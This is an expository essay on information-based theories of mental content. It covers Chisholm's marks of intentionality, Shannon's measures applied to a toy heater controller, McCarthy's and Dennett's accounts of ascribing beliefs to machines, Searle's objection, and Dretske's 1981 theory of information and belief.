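# Information-based theories of what machines believe and mean

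## What it is for a state to be about something, and how information is measured

Information-based theories of content hold that a state inside a person, an animal or a machine is about something because it carries information about that thing. The mercury in a thermometer carries information about the air temperature in the sense that it rises and falls with it. The theories try to explain belief and knowledge by starting from relations like this. Three lines of work shaped them most. From 1969 John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked when it makes sense to say that a machine believes something. In the 1980s the philosophers Fred Dretske and John Perry and the logician Jon Barwise tried to explain meaning itself through information. From the mid-1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who worked on robots, used a related idea to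 say what a machine knows from how its parts vary with its surroundings. Philosophers have since reformulated parts of this work in terms of probability, and researchers now ask the same questions about neural networks.

### The marks of intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Intentions have it, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears, so the word has no special connection to intending to act. The *content* of a belief is what the believer takes to be the case, the part after "that" in "she believes that the room is cold". Franz Brentano brought the notion of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, claiming that everything mental has it and nothing physical does. If he was right, no description of a machine's circuits could be a description of a belief. But his claim is open to doubt because, as Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality*,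 words, maps and fuel gauges are also about things, and none of them is a mental state. The usual reply is that they get their aboutness from the people who use them, and this reply started a long debate about machines.

Brentano wrote of objects that exist "in" the mind, and readers have argued ever since about what that means. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm replaced this wording with three tests that apply to sentences, which he set out in *Perceiving* (1957).

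A belief can be false. Whether James believes that there are tigers in India does not settle whether there are any.

A mental state can be about something that does not exist. Although Diogenes could sit in his tub only if the tub existed, he could look for an honest man even if there were none.

A report of a mental state can also turn from true to false when one term replaces another for the same thing. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower would later succeed Truman, but nobody knew then that Truman's successor was in command. Reports of kicking don't change in this way, since anyone who kicked Eisenhower that year kicked Truman's successor.

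The marks fit belief well but other things less well. Knowledge lacks the first mark, since nobody can know what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* raises this point against Chisholm. And some sentences that are not about minds have the third mark. Even if the creatures with hearts are exactly the creatures with kidneys, mammals run a greater risk of heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts, not because they have kidneys. So it is better to treat the marks as a description of belief than as a definition of aboutness.

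Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis was that we can always replace mental talk about physical things with plain descriptions, but cannot do so for people. People say that a cash register "knows that 7 and 5 are 12", for example, but they could say instead that pressing the two keys produces a slip marked 12. This is convincing for a cash register. A machine with millions of internal states also has a plain description, a complete circuit diagram with every current value filled in, but nobody could use it to predict what the machine will do next. McCarthy's case for machine beliefs starts from this problem.

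### From tree rings to people

The rings of a tree carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them. Adams makes the same point in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (2003) about fingerprints on a gun, which may contain information about who pulled the trigger before anyone lifts them. This sort of information doesn't require a mind, but nothing in the tree uses the rings as a record, and nobody made them to be one.

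A fuel gauge has a purpose, because engineers built it to show the level in the tank, and it can fail at that purpose. But only the driver uses the reading. In a thermostat, the reading controls what the machine itself does. James Watt's steam engine governor worked the same way in the 1780s. When the engine ran too fast, a pair of spinning arms swung outward and closed the steam valve. *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind* (Winning and Bechtel, 2016) uses the governor as its example of control.

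A robot with a stored map of a building goes further, because it can use one stored fact for many tasks and combine it with other facts. An animal acquires many of its states by learning, and no designer decided what they are for. A person does all this and can also hold beliefs about Zeus, prime numbers or next Thursday, and put them into words.

Chisholm's marks help show how far up this scale mere information gets. A compass needle carries information about where the North Pole is. Polar bears live there, but the needle carries no information about where they live, because no law of nature keeps them at the Pole. The needle therefore partly has the third mark. But information differs from belief when a law does link two facts. If temperature and air pressure vary together by law, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, mercury that carries information about one also carries information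 about the other. A person who has never heard of the law can believe something about the temperature and nothing about the pressure. The first mark is a bigger problem because, on the strict understanding, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which means information can't be false.

McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to something as simple as a thermostat. John Searle, the philosopher who became the best-known critic of such claims, once asked him what beliefs his thermostat had. In the passage from *Minds, Brains, and Science* reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy answers that it has three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that the temperature is fine. Searle told the story as a joke at McCarthy's expense, but it takes some work to say what is wrong with the answer. McCarthy makes a more careful claim in the abstract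 of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he writes that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what one knows about the machine's state.

There may be no single line between states that are beliefs and states that aren't. The cases differ in whether a state has a function, whether the system itself uses it, whether it combines with other states, whether it came from learning, and whether the system can put it into words. Theories that tie belief to different features will draw the line in different places.

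### Content and ascription

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions. The first is what gives a state its content, for example why a register means *cold* rather than *warm* or nothing. The second is when a person is justified in describing a system as having beliefs, a practice the literature calls *ascription*. An answer to one doesn't always settle the other. The needle of a fuel gauge plausibly has the content that the tank is half full, but nobody concludes that the car believes it. Someone who watches a sealed robot walk round to the back entrance every time may have excellent grounds for saying that it believes the front door is locked, without knowing which part of it has that content, or whether any single part does. McCarthy worked mainly on ascription and Dretske mainly on content, so some of their apparent conflict arises because they were answering different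 questions.

Speaks divides the first question into what gives a state its content and what makes the state a belief rather than a desire or a guess. This distinction matters for simple machines. If a register holds 1 and a heater starts, the 1 could be read as a report that the room is cold or as an order to heat it, and information alone does not determine which reading is correct.

Content is hard to explain because a theory of it must allow for error. Chisholm considered a proposal by the logician Rudolf Carnap, roughly that a word means, for a speaker, the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, mistakes it for a dog and calls it "Hund". Under Carnap's proposal, the fox meets the condition, so Karl's word covers foxes of that sort and he has made no mistake. Any theory that determines a state's content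 from whatever causes the state must explain how Karl can be wrong.

Most philosophers who work on content now reject Brentano's view that nothing more basic can explain content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Information is an attractive candidate for that something else because engineers already had an exact theory of it that did not refer to minds.

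### The heater controller

The theory is easiest to see on a very small machine. A heater controller sits in a room that is either cold or warm, with probability 1/2 each. A sensor sets a one-bit register, r. When the room is cold, r is 1 with probability 0.98; when the room is warm, r is 1 with probability 0.02. The heater runs when r = 1. The builders meant r = 1 to show that the room is cold, and the register is wrong 2% of the time. Multiplying out gives the probability of each combination:

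| | r = 1 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Room cold | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Room warm | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B. Since r = 1 half of the time,

P(cold given r = 1) = 0.49 / 0.50 = 0.98.

This equals the sensor's own success rate only because cold and warm are equally likely. If the same sensor were in a house where the room is cold only 2% of the time, P(cold given r = 1) would fall to 0.5, because false alarms in the many warm hours would be as common as true alarms. How reliable a reading is therefore depends on the machine's surroundings as well as on the machine.

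To measure how much the register tells an observer on average, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied it. For a variable X whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the *entropy* is

H(X) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and the unit is the *bit*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3, and a foregone conclusion has 0. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three modest demands: small changes in the probabilities make small changes in the measure, more equally likely options mean more uncertainty, and splitting a choice into stages leaves the total the same once one weights each stage by how often it comes up.

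*Mutual information* is the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains, on average, once one knows the other. Before anyone looks at the register, the state of the room has an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are 98 to 2 one way or the other, which leaves

−(0.98 log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits.

The mutual information between room and register is therefore about 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits. In the house that is rarely cold, it is about 0.10 bits.

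A register with 98% accuracy delivers 0.86 bits, not 0.98, for a reason Shannon illustrated with a channel that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. The channel transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If we counted correct digits instead, a receiver who ignored the line and flipped a coin would be right half the time and get credit for 500 bits a second, despite having received no information.

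### Why an amount is not a content

Shannon set meaning aside on purpose. He wrote that messages often have meaning, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of reproducing at one end a message selected at the other. Weaver, in his introduction to Shannon's theory, warned readers not to confuse information with meaning, since a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

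The controller shows why. If its wiring is reversed, so that r is 1 in 98% of warm moments and 2% of cold ones, the mutual information is still 0.86 bits, but r = 1 now indicates that the room is warm instead of cold. Mutual information is also an average over all occasions, so it is the same on a night when, under the original wiring, r = 1 in a warm room and misleads an observer. In an example from Adams, a firm picks Susan from eight equally likely candidates, which generates 3 bits. A clerk then writes "Tony" on the form. That is also one outcome out of eight, and so 3 bits, but none of them is about whom the firm picked.

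A total number of bits does not determine what a state is about, so any account that derives content from probabilities must consider which outcomes go with which. Isaac (2018) nevertheless disputes the view that Shannon's theory cannot analyse content, calling it "lore".

### Propositions as sets of situations

The standard choice for the content of a state is a *proposition* rather than a number. A proposition is modelled as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Sider, in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, describes it as a rule that returns true or false for each way the world might be. Charlow, in *Propositions as (Flexible) Types of Possibilities*, sets out the logician Jaakko Hintikka's reason for thinking of belief in these terms: to have a belief is to divide the possibilities into those that fit it and those that do not. For example, someone who thinks that the room is cold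 has ruled out every situation in which it is warm.

Two sentences can carry the same amount of information but differ in content. In the 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured the information in a sentence by the logarithm of 1 over its probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) recounts. If "the room is cold" and "the room is warm" each have a probability of one half, each carries 1 bit, even though no situation makes both true. A contradiction has probability zero, so by this measure it is infinitely informative. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this strange consequence, remarking that such a sentence is too informative to be true.

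The model has two problems of its own. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so on the usual view of names "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" are true in the same situations and count as one proposition, although a person can believe the first and doubt the second. The model therefore fails to capture the third of Chisholm's marks. It also implies that a believer believes everything that follows from its beliefs, because a proposition that follows from another is true in every situation where the other is true. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*, and no person has it. Charlow reviews repairs to both problems, such as including situations that are not really possible.

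The model for a machine with one register has four possible situations, one for each cell of the table. The proposition that the room is cold is the set of the two situations in the top row, and the proposition that r = 1 is the set of the two in the left-hand column. One proposition guarantees another when the first set lies wholly inside the second. The set for r = 1 does not lie wholly inside the set for cold, because it includes the situation in which the room is warm and r = 1, which has a probability of 0.01. So r = 1 only makes it very likely that the room is cold. If we exclude that situation on the ground that the sensor is working, r = 1 guarantees that the room is cold.

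## McCarthy, Dennett and the ascription of beliefs to machines, 1969 to 1979

McCarthy came to the subject of machine belief through a programming problem. He and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that would store facts as sentences of formal logic and act once it had proved that a plan would reach its goal. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), they explain that such a program needs facts about what people know as well as facts about the physical world.

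One of their examples is a safe. If a person has a key that fits the safe, the safe will be open after that person uses the key. A combination works differently, because anyone who dials 34125 opens the safe whose combination is 34125, and there is nothing they need to "have". Yet the plan "dial the combination" is useless to somebody who doesn't know it. So McCarthy and Hayes introduced a term for person p's idea of the combination in situation s, and wrote the knowledge as an equation:

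idea-of-combination(p, safe, s) = combination(safe).

With this fact, the program can prove that p can open the safe. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a general term, "p's idea of x", but Chisholm's third mark prevented it. Ordinary logic lets one substitute equals for equals, so if John's telephone number is 321-7580, anyone who merely understood that number would count as knowing that it was John's.

McCarthy and Hayes also explained why a complete physical description would not be an adequate substitute. They called a representation *epistemologically adequate* if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. A list of every particle's position might be complete, but nobody could use it to record that John is at home.

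They then tentatively suggested a way to judge a rule that lists, for each state of a machine, the propositions we should regard it as believing. They would count the rule as a reasonable notion of belief for that machine if the listed beliefs are consistent and correct, new ones follow from old ones, true facts about the machine's surroundings cause it to believe them, and the machine does what it believes it should do. We cannot test a single belief this way, because it is easy to invent a rule that makes any one ascription true.

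### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar position by thinking about prediction. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His main example is a chess computer, whose next move an opponent might try to predict in three ways.

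From the *physical stance*, the opponent would predict the computer's moves by tracing the effects of every current through its circuits, which is possible in principle but impractical. From the *design stance*, the opponent would follow the program step by step and assume that no part breaks down. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which the opponent assumes that the design is a good one and works out the most rational move given the computer's goals, the rules and the information it has. The same person can switch between stances without contradiction, and someone repairing the machine will need the physical one.

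Dennett thought it did not matter whether we call the computer's information "beliefs", since we make the same prediction either way. But he denied that speaking of information avoids intentional concepts. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and knows no English possesses the information in it in some sense, but cannot act on it. The computer must possess information in a stronger sense, which Dennett held to be as intentional as belief. Anyone who hopes to explain belief through the information a system has must therefore also explain what it is for a system to have information.

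The intentional stance works only if the system is rational. Suppose a mouse can see a cat to the left and cheese to the right. We predict that it will go right, but this assumes that the mouse can infer "I had better not go left" from "there is a cat to the left". If we ascribe beliefs to it and assume nothing about what it concludes from them, we can't rule out any behaviour. A perfectly rational system would be logically omniscient, and Dennett accepted that no actual system is. But he refused to build a permitted amount of irrationality into the concept of belief. He compared doing so to changing the rules of chess to allow up to three illegal moves a game because poor players make that many. When a system has too many lapses, he thought, we should stop talking about its beliefs and go back to predicting its behaviour from its design.

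Dennett also required that most of a believer's beliefs be true. We can trick a mouse into a false belief, but he argued that a system for producing false beliefs "cannot even be given a coherent description".

Ascribing beliefs to machines was not meant to explain intelligence. Dennett wrote that a theorist who calls some event in the brain a "message" assumes a reader intelligent enough to understand it. He compared this to taking out a loan, which the theorist repays by finding a mechanism that does the reader's job without understanding anything.

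### When an ascription is legitimate and when it is useful

McCarthy agreed with most of Dennett's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines, but wanted criteria for ascribing a particular belief to a particular machine. He gave them in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. (The Stanford AI memo of that title is unreliable. McCarthy (1986) told Dennett in a letter that his secretary had printed the wrong file.)

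McCarthy defines an ascription as *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Legitimacy is easiest to judge when we know how a machine works, as with a thermostat, but then we hardly need to mention its beliefs. Ascription is most useful when we know very little about what is inside the machine.

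Ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful even to someone who has the complete program. The listing does not show the program's current state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. McCarthy's best example is a time-sharing system, the software that divides one large computer among many users. If the system does not run someone's job, a programmer might suppose it believes that the job has just run, or that the user's quota is exhausted. The programmer can often test these hypotheses even while knowing little about how the system works internally.

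McCarthy's reasons all concern the limits of whoever is describing the machine. He tried to show that even an observer who knew the whole physics of its world would need to ascribe beliefs. He imagined robots in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The robots know the rule and the starting position, but they cannot calculate the future in time to use it. A general shortcut would lead to a contradiction, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy concluded, without claiming a proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to other robots.

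McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time because the machines he knew had "rather varied little minds". He later explained in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) that if we first define a mind by most of the qualities of the human one, we will conclude that the machines have no minds, and we will lose the help that everyday psychology could give us. The piecemeal approach also made him stricter than Dennett about chess programs. In his view, the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost no general beliefs about chess. He also thought that a program could use a rule of logic without believing it, since it can infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" without being able to represent any fact about inference.

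### Concepts that belong to an approximate theory

McCarthy thought that philosophers had trouble defining mental concepts because their methods of definition were too weak, and he proposed two new ones. He called the first *definition relative to an approximate theory*.

Suppose we call a machine's output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To apply this, we have to imagine the intentions changed and everything else left alone, and it's unclear what state of the whole physical world that would be. McCarthy's answer was that the question needs an answer only inside a simplified theory. Let the theory describe some part of reality by three quantities, x, y and z, which determine a fourth:

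u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5.

When x, y and z are all 1, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true in the theory, because the theory lets us change x while holding y and z fixed. Someone could object that y would also have changed in the real world. That is an objection to the theory, and we settle it by asking how well the theory fits a large body of facts. Because they share a theory of skiing, two ski instructors can agree that a pupil would not have fallen if she had bent her knees, without imagining another world in full detail.

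More generally, a detailed theory has states s and the approximate theory has simpler states s′. A condition determines when the approximate theory applies, and a relation determines which s′ corresponds to which s. Some quantities in the approximate theory match quantities in the detailed one. Others have no natural counterpart, so defining them in terms of s would look arbitrary. If belief is a concept of this kind, it can be usable even if nothing in the machine's wiring seems to correspond to it.

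### Grading a whole assignment of beliefs

The second method is *second-order structural definition*. A "structural" definition refers to the machine's internal state instead of its behaviour. McCarthy distrusted behavioural definitions because one mental state can prevent another from showing. For example, someone may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

If we know the structure of a particular machine, we can write down a predicate B(s, p) that is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. We can choose any language for the sentences, and the machine need not contain them. But McCarthy thought that no single formula picks out the beliefs of every machine in every environment.

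So he moved up a level and defined a predicate that applies to candidate predicates:

β(W, M, B): B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W.

"Good" means that B gives the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. McCarthy's criteria for β are deliberately loose. The beliefs in each state should include fairly obvious consequences of some of the others, and should be as consistent as possible. They should change reasonably, with new beliefs following from old ones or coming from messages or observations. If we also ascribe goals, the machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve them. If it makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we have given it a goal that involves lying. If two assignments explain the outputs and changes of state equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs, so we ascribe no beliefs to a stone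 because it does nothing that they would help explain.

On McCarthy's definition, a machine believes p in state s if *every* reasonably good B ascribes that belief to it in s. This is a milder requirement than Dennett's rationality, since believing "fairly obvious consequences" falls well short of logical omniscience. The definition is also vague, as McCarthy admitted. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz later worked out a formal theory of ascription.

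### The thermostat and Searle's objection

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribed to it the three beliefs that he listed for Searle and the goal that the room should be OK. The beliefs come from observation and lead to actions that suit the goal, so the ascription fits his criteria well. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, whether about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on. The thermostat also need not understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to our language.

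McCarthy conceded that the intellectual benefit of ascribing beliefs to thermostats was modest, but pointed out that thermostats with quite different mechanisms have the same belief structure. That may be the best defence of the example. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that explaining behaviour by beliefs and wants is justified when it reveals patterns that a chemical explanation would miss.

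Claims about what a thermostat believes can also be false. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Both guesses were wrong, and the actual cause was a stuck valve.

Searle thought this approach ascribed beliefs far too freely. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the paper that introduced his Chinese room argument, Searle (1980) insisted that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that any theory denying this is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts it. But he also explained why it matters. If thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as children, "now the mind is everywhere", and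 a science of the mind can't tell us what we wanted to learn from it, which is what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he had never credited all machinery with beliefs, and that telephones and light switches have none. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only where the beliefs satisfy suitable axioms and are the best way to express what someone knows about the system. For example, one can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared including such a trivial case in a theory to including 0 and 1 among the numbers, although nobody needs a number system to count one thing.

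This deals with the telephones, but it does less to meet Searle's demand that the difference between minds and other things lie in the things themselves, because the best way to express what a child knows about a thermostat may not be the best way to express what an engineer knows. Dennett later defended a view of this kind against Searle at length. A bigger problem, which I think was wrongly overlooked in the exchange, comes from McCarthy's own test, that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. If we learn that a person believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may fetch a jumper, complain, or worry about the pipes. If we learn it of a thermostat, we learn one thing about the furnace, which is hardly the same information.

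### Rival assignments for the heater controller

If β allowed very different assignments of belief for the same machine, there would be little sense in asking what the machine believes. McCarthy thought this would almost never happen, and compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker usually cannot prove that a solution is unique, but two sensible solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. McCarthy (1986) wrote that a simple substitution cipher has only one reading once the message is around 20 letters long. In his letter to Dennett, he added that rival interpretations arise only when the problem has some symmetry, and that any reasonably elaborate robot would have just one interpretation. The cipher analogy does not prove this, and the result about ciphers holds when the key is much shorter than the message, so an assignment of beliefs would have to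 be simple compared with the behaviour it explains.

The heater controller is a very short message. It has one bit of state and one action, and at least three assignments fit what it does:

| Assignment | Belief when r = 1 | Belief when r = 0 | Goal | How often the belief is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The room is cold | The room is warm | Keep the room warm | 98% |
| Reversed | The room is warm | The room is cold | Heat warm rooms and leave cold ones alone | 2% |
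| Hedged | The room is cold or the sensor is wrong | The room is warm or the sensor is wrong | Keep the room warm | 100% |

The reversed assignment makes the controller's actions rational, given its odd goal, but Dennett's requirement that beliefs be mostly true rules the assignment out. McCarthy's 1979 list has no such requirement. He did, however, want beliefs about the environment to be observations drawn from signals on the input lines, and a signal that usually accompanies cold is a poor basis for believing that the room is warm.

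The hedged assignment is harder to dismiss. If it and the plain one both count as reasonably good, the controller believes only what both assign to it, which is that the room is cold or the sensor is wrong. McCarthy would have had a practical reason to prefer the plain assignment. Engineers often find a fault by identifying a false belief and then looking for what produced it, but the hedged assignment never gives the controller a false belief. He made a similar choice for the thermostat, saying that to allow for errors in the thermometer we should ascribe beliefs about what the temperature is.

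On the plain assignment, the controller falsely believes that the room is cold whenever r = 1 in a warm room, which happens 1% of the time. The theory allows this because β grades the assignment as a whole, and a good assignment can include false beliefs. But Dennett's requirement is less clear-cut, because in the house that is cold only 2% of the time, 98% of the controller's beliefs are still true, while its belief that the room is cold is true only half the time.

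In McCarthy's theory, information is mainly something the speaker has. He wrote that we ascribe beliefs to a machine to express the information available to us about it, which means distinguishing its present state from others it might have been in. Anyone who hears that the controller thinks the room is cold learns that r = 1, which is 1 bit about the machine and enough to predict the heater. If we disconnect the sensor and let the register flip at random, the listener still learns 1 bit about the machine and can still predict the heater, but learns nothing about the room. McCarthy's call for observations counts against saying that this register holds a belief about the cold, but he did not say what connection between a state and the cold would make the state an observation of cold.

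## Dretske's theory of information and belief, 1981

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to explain that connection. Unlike McCarthy, he wanted a kind of information that existed before there was anyone to describe anything.

Dretske (1983) summarized the book in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, where he complained that cognitive scientists usually regard information as something minds impose on meaningless events. He thought this was backwards, because a theory that starts with creatures that already interpret events can't explain why people can interpret them and television sets can't. So he took information to be an objective feature of the world, "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". He had been working since the 1960s on what must connect a perceiver to a thing for the perceiver to know about it. Dretske (2010), in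 *Información, computación y cognición*, recalled hoping that the vocabulary of communication theory would let him say this more clearly.

### The definition

Dretske agreed that Shannon's amounts of information are not contents. But the amounts are calculated from conditional probabilities, and he used these to define the content of a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

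P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, and P(s is F, given k alone) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at s. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left if and only if the probability of this, given the reading, is 1.

The condition that the probability given k alone must be less than 1 excludes anything the receiver already knew and anything that could not have been otherwise. No signal carries the information that 7 and 5 are 12, for example, since that had a probability of 1 before the signal arrived. Dretske therefore limited his account of knowledge to what we learn by perception about things that might have been different.

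The information a signal carries can depend heavily on k, what the receiver already knows. Suppose a chess player knows that her opponent's knight could have moved to only two squares, because his own pieces block the others. If she learns that it didn't go to one of them, she has the information that it is on the other. An onlooker who doesn't know where the other pieces are gets only the information that the knight isn't on the first square. The definition may look circular, because k refers to knowledge and Dretske wanted to explain knowledge by information. He answered that the receiver got that knowledge from earlier signals, so we can apply the definition again to those, and continue until we reach signals that needed no prior knowledge. For a simple machine, k is empty from the start.

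The definition implies that information can't be false. If the signal has occurred and guarantees that s is F, then s is F. Infinite cases need more care, because an event with probability zero can still happen. Dretske held that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

The probabilities have to reflect laws of nature, not just counts of past cases. Suppose that whenever a man calls his sister, a stranger in another city happens to call a friend. The ringing of the friend's phone carries no information about the man's call, because nothing connects the two events. For the same reason, a thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not of the room next door, even if both are at 72°F. It would not read 72 unless its own room were at 72, but it could still read 72 if the room next door were at a different temperature.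 A count of past cases would give the coincidence between the calls a probability of 1, so Dretske can't mean frequencies by "probability". It is less clear what he can mean instead, and the philosopher Barry Loewer pressed him on this.

One signal usually carries many pieces of information. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it isn't a circle. Dretske called the second and third pieces *nested* in the first. Nesting can also depend on physical facts, such as how a doorbell is wired. If the bell rings only when someone presses the button, the information that someone is pressing the button is nested in the information that the bell is ringing. This is one way information differs from the meaning of a sentence. When Herman says that he won't come to the party, his words mean only that, although his saying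 them may carry the information that he speaks English or that he dislikes the host.

### Why the probability must be exactly 1

Dretske gave three arguments for the strict requirement that the probability be 1. One concerns conjunctions. Suppose the threshold were 0.9 instead, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that a thing is red and 0.91 probable that it is round. The signal would then carry both pieces of information. But the probability that the thing is both red and round could be below 0.9 (about 0.83 if the two are independent), in which case the signal would not carry the information that it is both. Dretske found this unacceptable.

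His next argument rests on what he called the *xerox principle*: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. Without this principle, Dretske thought, information could not flow from an object to an eye and on to a brain. A lower threshold violates it. Imagine that we add a lamp to the heater controller, and that the lamp copies the register correctly 98% of the time, with errors unrelated to the sensor's. Let the threshold be 0.97. The register carries information about the room and the lamp carries information about the register, since both probabilities are 0.98. But the probability that the room is cold, given that the lamp is lit, is

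0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.961,

which is too low. The information about the room has disappeared even though neither link lost it. After a chain of fifty such links the probability is about 0.56, hardly better than a coin toss.

The remaining argument concerns knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking can't know that it is red. Dretske asked why we should say that they have the information that it is red. Raising the threshold doesn't help. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is 99.9999% likely to lose, but no holder knows before the draw that theirs will. For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery makes each ticket's probability of losing higher than the threshold. Even with only 51 tickets, each holder has a better reason to expect to lose than the controller's register gives for thinking the room is cold.

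The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Dretske's summary with commentaries by other researchers. In one of these, *Probability and information*, Suppes accepted the results about conjunctions and copies but denied that they were objections to a lower threshold. He pointed out that we are generally less sure of a conclusion the more separate pieces of evidence it needs, and that information does decay as people pass it on, which we expect and plan for. I think Suppes is right. The first two arguments show that information with a lower threshold would not behave like knowledge. That matters only if information must be what distinguishes knowing from guessing, so Dretske's case depends on his third argument.

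In Dretske's theory, to know by perception that s is F is to have a belief that s is F which is caused or sustained by the information that s is F. Information causes a belief when the features of the signal that carry the information produce the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. If hearing that pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, you know it. If any noise at the door would have convinced you, you don't know it, even though the same knocks produced your belief.

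You also can't know that Jimmy is home by seeing him come in if it might have been his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. But your belief itself doesn't have to be a reliable sign of anything. A gullible man who would believe anyone who told him there were elephants in the garden still knows they are there when he sees them.

### Three orders of intentionality

Dretske's definition gives even a fuel gauge a small degree of intentionality, which philosophers had taken to be special to minds. His book distinguishes three orders of intentionality, ranked by how finely a state's content can separate properties that occur together.

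A state has the first order of intentionality if it can have the content that s is F without the content that s is G, even when everything that is F happens to be G. If all spheres happen to be plastic, for example, a nerve cell can carry the information that something is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. A state has the second order if this is possible even when a law of nature makes every F a G, and the third if it is possible even when logic, mathematics or the meanings of words make every F a G. Beliefs have all three orders, since someone can believe that a box holds 12 eggs and have no belief about whether the number of eggs is the cube root of 1,728.

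Information has only the first degree of intentionality. Anything that carries the information that a liquid is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen, because a law of nature links the two. Dretske concluded that voltmeters and radios have "traces of mentality", and that we differ from them in the degree of our intentionality and in how we use the information we receive.

To get from information to belief, Dretske had to explain how a state that carries many pieces of information can have only one content, and how that content can be false. He answered the first question by taking the most specific piece as the content. By the definition that Cohen's *Information and Content* takes from Dretske's book, a structure has the *semantic content* that p if it carries the information that p and carries no other information in which p is nested. The information that a figure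 is a rectangle is nested in the information that it is a square, so a structure whose semantic content is that the figure is a square does not also have the semantic content that it is a rectangle. The theory therefore avoids at least the simplest form of logical omniscience, in which a believer believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

### Losing information in order to classify

In the chapter *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) uses two engineering terms in a new way to explain how a nervous system comes to contain structures with such selective content. A signal carries the information that s is F in *digital* form if it carries no information about s more specific than that, and in *analog* form if it does. The statement that there is coffee in a cup conveys that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup conveys it in analog form, because it can't show that there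 is coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and what the cup looks like.

Dretske's model of the change from one form to the other is a speedometer connected to four tones that tell a learner driver when to change gear. The car can travel at any whole number of miles per hour from 0 to 99, and all 100 speeds are equally likely. The needle therefore carries log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. The tones carry less:

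| Tone | Speeds | Bits when it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 to 14 | 2.74 |
| Second | 15 to 24 | 3.32 |
| Third | 25 to 49 | 2.00 |
| Highest | 50 to 99 | 1.00 |

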